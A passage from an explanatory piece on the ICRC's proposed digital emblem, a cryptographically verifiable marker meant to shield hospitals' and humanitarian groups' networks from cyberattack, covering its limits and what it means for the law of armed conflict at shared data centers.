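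The ICRC has been developing a narrower kind of declaration, called a digital emblem. A red cross on a hospital's roof marks the building as legally protected, and the digital emblem would similarly mark the servers, network addresses and data of medical services and certain humanitarian organizations. One design uses cryptographic certificates, so that an attacker's software can check whether a recognized authority approved the emblem. Attackers can do this without revealing themselves, which matters because they won't check for an emblem if checking gives them away.

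The emblem is best suited to cyberattacks. Self-spreading malicious software could be designed to check for it and leave a hospital's systems alone. A missile can't do this, although the officers planning the strike could check beforehand. Banks, payment companies and power utilities couldn't use the emblem, so it would cover only a small part of what a shared cloud does for civilians. It might also help criminals or hostile governments find the hospitals they want to attack.

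If a data center held both a hospital's records and an army's software, the emblem wouldn't stop it from being a military objective, but it could still affect whether a strike was lawful. An attacker that had seen the emblem would have to count the possible harm to patients before deciding to fire, and could hardly claim afterward that it didn't know they might be harmed.
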